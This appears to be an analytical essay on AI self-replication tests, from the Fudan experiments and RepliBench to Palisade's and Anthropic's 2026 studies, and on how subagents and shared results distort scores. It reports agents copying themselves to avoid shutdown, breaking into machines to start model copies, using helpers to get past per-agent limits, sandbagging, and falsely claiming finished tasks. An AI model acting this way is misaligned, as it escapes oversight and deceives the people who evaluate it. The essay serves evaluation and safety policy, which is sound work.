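A few months before RepliBench, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had asked models to carry out the whole replication process. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) connected two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), to software that let them run commands, and told each model to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end and no person had helped.

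Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the agents usually explored the computer first, worked out how they themselves were running, made a plan and changed it when something went wrong. Some killed other programs that got in the way, or restarted the system to clear a hardware error. One trial failed because the agent shut down its own process by mistake.

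Pan and colleagues also tried two longer scenarios. In one, the agent had to detect that it was about to be shut down and copy itself before that happened. In the other, it had to copy itself and instruct the copy to do the same. They concluded that such systems might eventually form an "AI species" and collude against people.

The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The agents already had access to their own weights, which would be the hardest part for a closed model. They did not have to pay for a computer, get past an identity check or hide from anyone. They only had to copy files, start a program and fix errors, which took about 30 steps. There were also few trials. Llama's five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 19 to 81 per cent, and Qwen's nine in ten with a rate from about 55 to nearly 100, so the experiment is only weak evidence that Qwen was better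 than Llama.

A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), defends the design. Earlier evaluations had tested only subtasks, and their results had suggested that models lacked the planning and persistence to replicate. Testing the whole process can show that a model can connect the steps, which separate tasks cannot show. This is a fair point, but the process it tested was short because the researchers had removed the difficult parts. *SOCK*, a later benchmark by Chavarria, Raizada and colleagues (2025), requires more than a running copy to count an agent as able to replicate itself.

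### Newer tests

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether an AI agent could carry out the whole process of replication. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the agent had to break into another computer, install the necessary software, transfer a set of model weights and start a working copy, which then tried to do the same to the next machine. The researchers told the agent which computers to attack but not what vulnerabilities they had. In one run, an agent based on Qwen 3.6 left copies on computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

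In Palisade's tests, the best success rate rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than a year later. GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its attempts. Claude and GPT cannot reach their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen on the target machine instead of copying themselves. Their success rates therefore measure how well a model can break into a computer and start a different model there. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves, and the better of the two versions tested succeeded in about a third of its attempts.

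A Claude agent that starts Qwen on another machine gains a helper with different training. Qwen may do things that Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse. In this respect it is less restricted than a copy of Claude would be, although it is also less capable.

Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers had planted the security flaws. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much weaker results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every machine would attract attention. In Palisade's simulator, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. The Decoder notes that this figure assumes an unlimited supply of equally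 weak targets, and that Palisade presents it as an upper limit.

Anthropic has since tested whether models could find poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports the results, which the company announced on 12 October. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests where Anthropic had removed some of the security steps.

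Anthropic extrapolates that small models will manage the whole process by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. It also expects such copies to spread slowly, but the last column of the table above has the least in it for this case. There is no central place to switch the copies off, and the owner of an oven is unlikely to notice that the oven is running a language model.

### What a low score leaves open

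AISI designed RepliBench partly to support the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to replicate by itself. If a model cannot do all the tasks, it probably cannot replicate by itself. Doing each task separately does not show that a model can replicate, since it may still fail to combine them.

A low score on a replication evaluation does not show whether limits on individual agents hold when those agents can start subagents. Suppose a company tests a model, finds that it fails the identity check and cannot keep a copy running, and reports a low risk of replication. The company then releases a coding agent based on the model, with a token budget for each instance and permission to start subagents. The agent can multiply its budget by starting 20 subagents. It needs none of the tested skills because the harness supplies the computers, the weights stay where they are, and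 the company pays the bill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that "delegate hours of work to other agents" as part of ordinary work at Anthropic.

The same goes for an instance that the agent reaches through another account, for which it needs a valid key and the ability to send a request. RepliBench includes a version of replication in which the agent calls a hosted model instead of taking weights, so it covers copied agent files on a rented server better than the public discussion of weights might suggest. But that version still tests whether the agent can set itself up somewhere new, which it does not need to do to get extra labour.

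Starting a subagent is not evidence that a model could replicate. A model that could not install a program or rent a server could still start a thousand subagents if the harness allowed it. When a news report describes an AI system as having "copied itself", it therefore helps to know where the copy ran, who supplied the computer and whether the system had to obtain any weights.

Helpers also weaken the argument from inability. RepliBench tests whether one agent has every ability, but a group needs only one member with each ability. An agent that fails the identity check could work with another agent, or a person, who already has a verified account. AISI partly acknowledges this when it writes that models would face barriers in the financial system "without human enablers". The Hugging Face agents shared credentials and tools in this way. A developer who relies on one missing ability has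 to show that nobody the agent can contact can supply it, which is much harder than showing that the agent failed a test.

### Scoring an agent that can start helpers

An evaluation usually gives the agent a fixed amount of time or number of tokens to make scores comparable. If the limit applies to each instance, every subagent gets its own allowance, so the total effort behind a score is no longer fixed. An agent with a slightly better model but no subagents might then score lower than one that uses them.

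An agent that gives the same task to ten subagents gets ten attempts within a single run. If each attempt succeeds 7 per cent of the time, the pass@10 calculation implies that the agent's score could rise from 7 to 52 per cent without any improvement in the model. This requires that the agent can recognise a successful attempt, that the subagents don't all make the same mistake, and that a failed attempt does no damage. The last condition often fails in replication, because ten clumsy attempts to copy a model's weights are more likely than one to alert the security team.

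The software around a model, called a harness, affects its results. AISI used a standard set of programming problems to compare basic harnesses with the best ones from outside developers. In late 2024 the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, though the gap has since narrowed. A tool for starting subagents is another harness feature, and it may matter more than others because it can increase the amount of work done as well as organise it.

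The helper may also run a different model. If a small model can call a large one, the score mostly reflects what the large model can do. Delegation occurred on a modest scale in Palisade's experiment. Futurism reports that in some runs the first agent stole the credentials and then created a "sub-agent" to carry out the replication. If both agents ran the same model, the result still fairly measures what that model can achieve in that harness, but it less clearly measures what a single instance can do within its own limits.

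Agents that did not spawn one another can also affect one another's scores. AISI normally runs each model on each task ten times and uses the variation to estimate the error, which works only if the runs are independent. If the agent in one run finds a solution and leaves it where the agents in the other nine can read it, a task that a lone agent solves once in ten attempts could appear to have a success rate of 100 per cent. OpenAI's agents shared the correct flags for ExploitGym in this way, so the test's scores could have been meaningless even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face.

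If a product will have subagents, a test without them will underestimate what people and the model can do with it, so these problems don't justify banning subagents from evaluations. Testers can instead set one budget for the whole tree of agents and report the total tokens, the number of instances and the model each instance ran. They can also run the evaluation with and without subagents to show how much of the score comes from delegation. They can give each run its own copy of any shared service, then search the transcripts for messages from other runs.

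### Ability and inclination

All the main tests tell the agent what to do, so they measure whether it can replicate, not whether it would do so unprompted. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* makes this criticism of the Fudan experiments, in which the researchers told the agent to copy itself even in the shutdown scenario. The Decoder makes the same distinction about Palisade's work.

| Test | What made it easier than the real task | Result | What it measures |
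|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | The agent had its own weights and faced no security | 5 and 9 successes in 10 trials | Ability |
| RepliBench, April 2025 | Separate tasks, some with simulated services | Best model above 50% on 15 of 20 evaluations, with ten attempts | Ability, reduced by refusals |
| AISI, early 2023 to summer 2025 | 11 simplified evaluations | Under 5% to over 60% | Ability, reduced by refusals |
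| Palisade, May 2026 | Planted flaws, named targets; closed models installed Qwen | 6% to 81% | Ability |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Some security steps removed | GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence | Ability |

AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, skip parts that seemed unethical, or refuse to continue once they noticed the environment was a simulation. The benchmark counts these as failures, although the model may have been able to do the task. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when told to, but an automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts found no model reasoning openly about doing it unprompted.

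One instance may attempt a task that another refused, so testers measuring what an agent tree can do should report refusals separately from failed attempts.

In April 2025, AISI suggested that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motive, might be stopping models from escaping human control. It cited experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their weights elsewhere to reach a goal. By the end of that year, models' scores on AISI's own measure of ability had risen sharply, but AISI reported no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. The behaviour may need a particular combination of goal and opportunity that the experiments supplied and ordinary use seldom does. It may also be too rare for anyone to have seen it yet.

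Rare behaviour is difficult to rule out by testing. If an agent tries to replicate in one run out of 10,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will make no attempt in a test of 1,000 runs. At the same rate, a company that starts 100,000 instances a day would have about ten attempts a day. Tests of whether an agent is inclined to replicate also have to look like ordinary work, or the agent may behave well because it recognises a test.

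An agent's inclination to copy itself depends on its instructions as well as its model. *Personality Self-Replicators* therefore proposes measuring how often agents with a range of personalities try to copy themselves, separately from whether they can. It also separates keeping one copy running for a week from creating more copies. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in Gulf News that the agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated because training had rewarded them for it. If he is right, any change in training could change the result of an inclination test, and a reassuring result for one model would not apply to the next.

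No replication test measures how often an agent looks for a helper when a limit blocks it, which is the inclination that matters most for per-agent limits. The recorded cases show that agents sometimes do this. A tester could measure it by giving an agent an ordinary task that it cannot finish within its permissions, providing a helper that could finish it, and recording whether the agent stops and reports the problem, asks the user for permission, or gets the helper to do the work. A separate check, which would not need a dangerous model or a simulated bank, could instruct an agent to use the helper and show whether the harness prevents it.

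### Replication in safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which abilities in a new model would require stronger safeguards. These frameworks seem to have become less strict about replication. Live in the Future, a website critical of the change, claims that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger ASL-3 safeguards, the third level in Anthropic's system. It also claims that OpenAI now treats replication as a research topic, so the company could sell a model that shows the ability. These are the site's own summaries, and the exact conditions in each framework matter more than how it classifies replication.

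Palisade found that success in its test rose along with general hacking and coding ability, according to The Decoder. A threshold for cyberattacks may therefore catch many of the same models as a separate replication threshold, which is an argument for dropping the separate one. But an agent needs very little hacking to copy its text files to a rented server and call a hosted model. A cyber threshold could miss such an agent, and so could a replication threshold that covers only stolen weights.

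Even a strict replication threshold would not cover subagents. A developer could find that a model is well below the threshold and then run 10,000 instances of it on its own servers, with no limits on their combined work beyond those on each instance. To cover this, a framework would have to specify how many instances may work together, how much they may spend in total and who can stop them all. Those requirements would apply to the deployment, so they could change even when the model and its test scores stayed the same.
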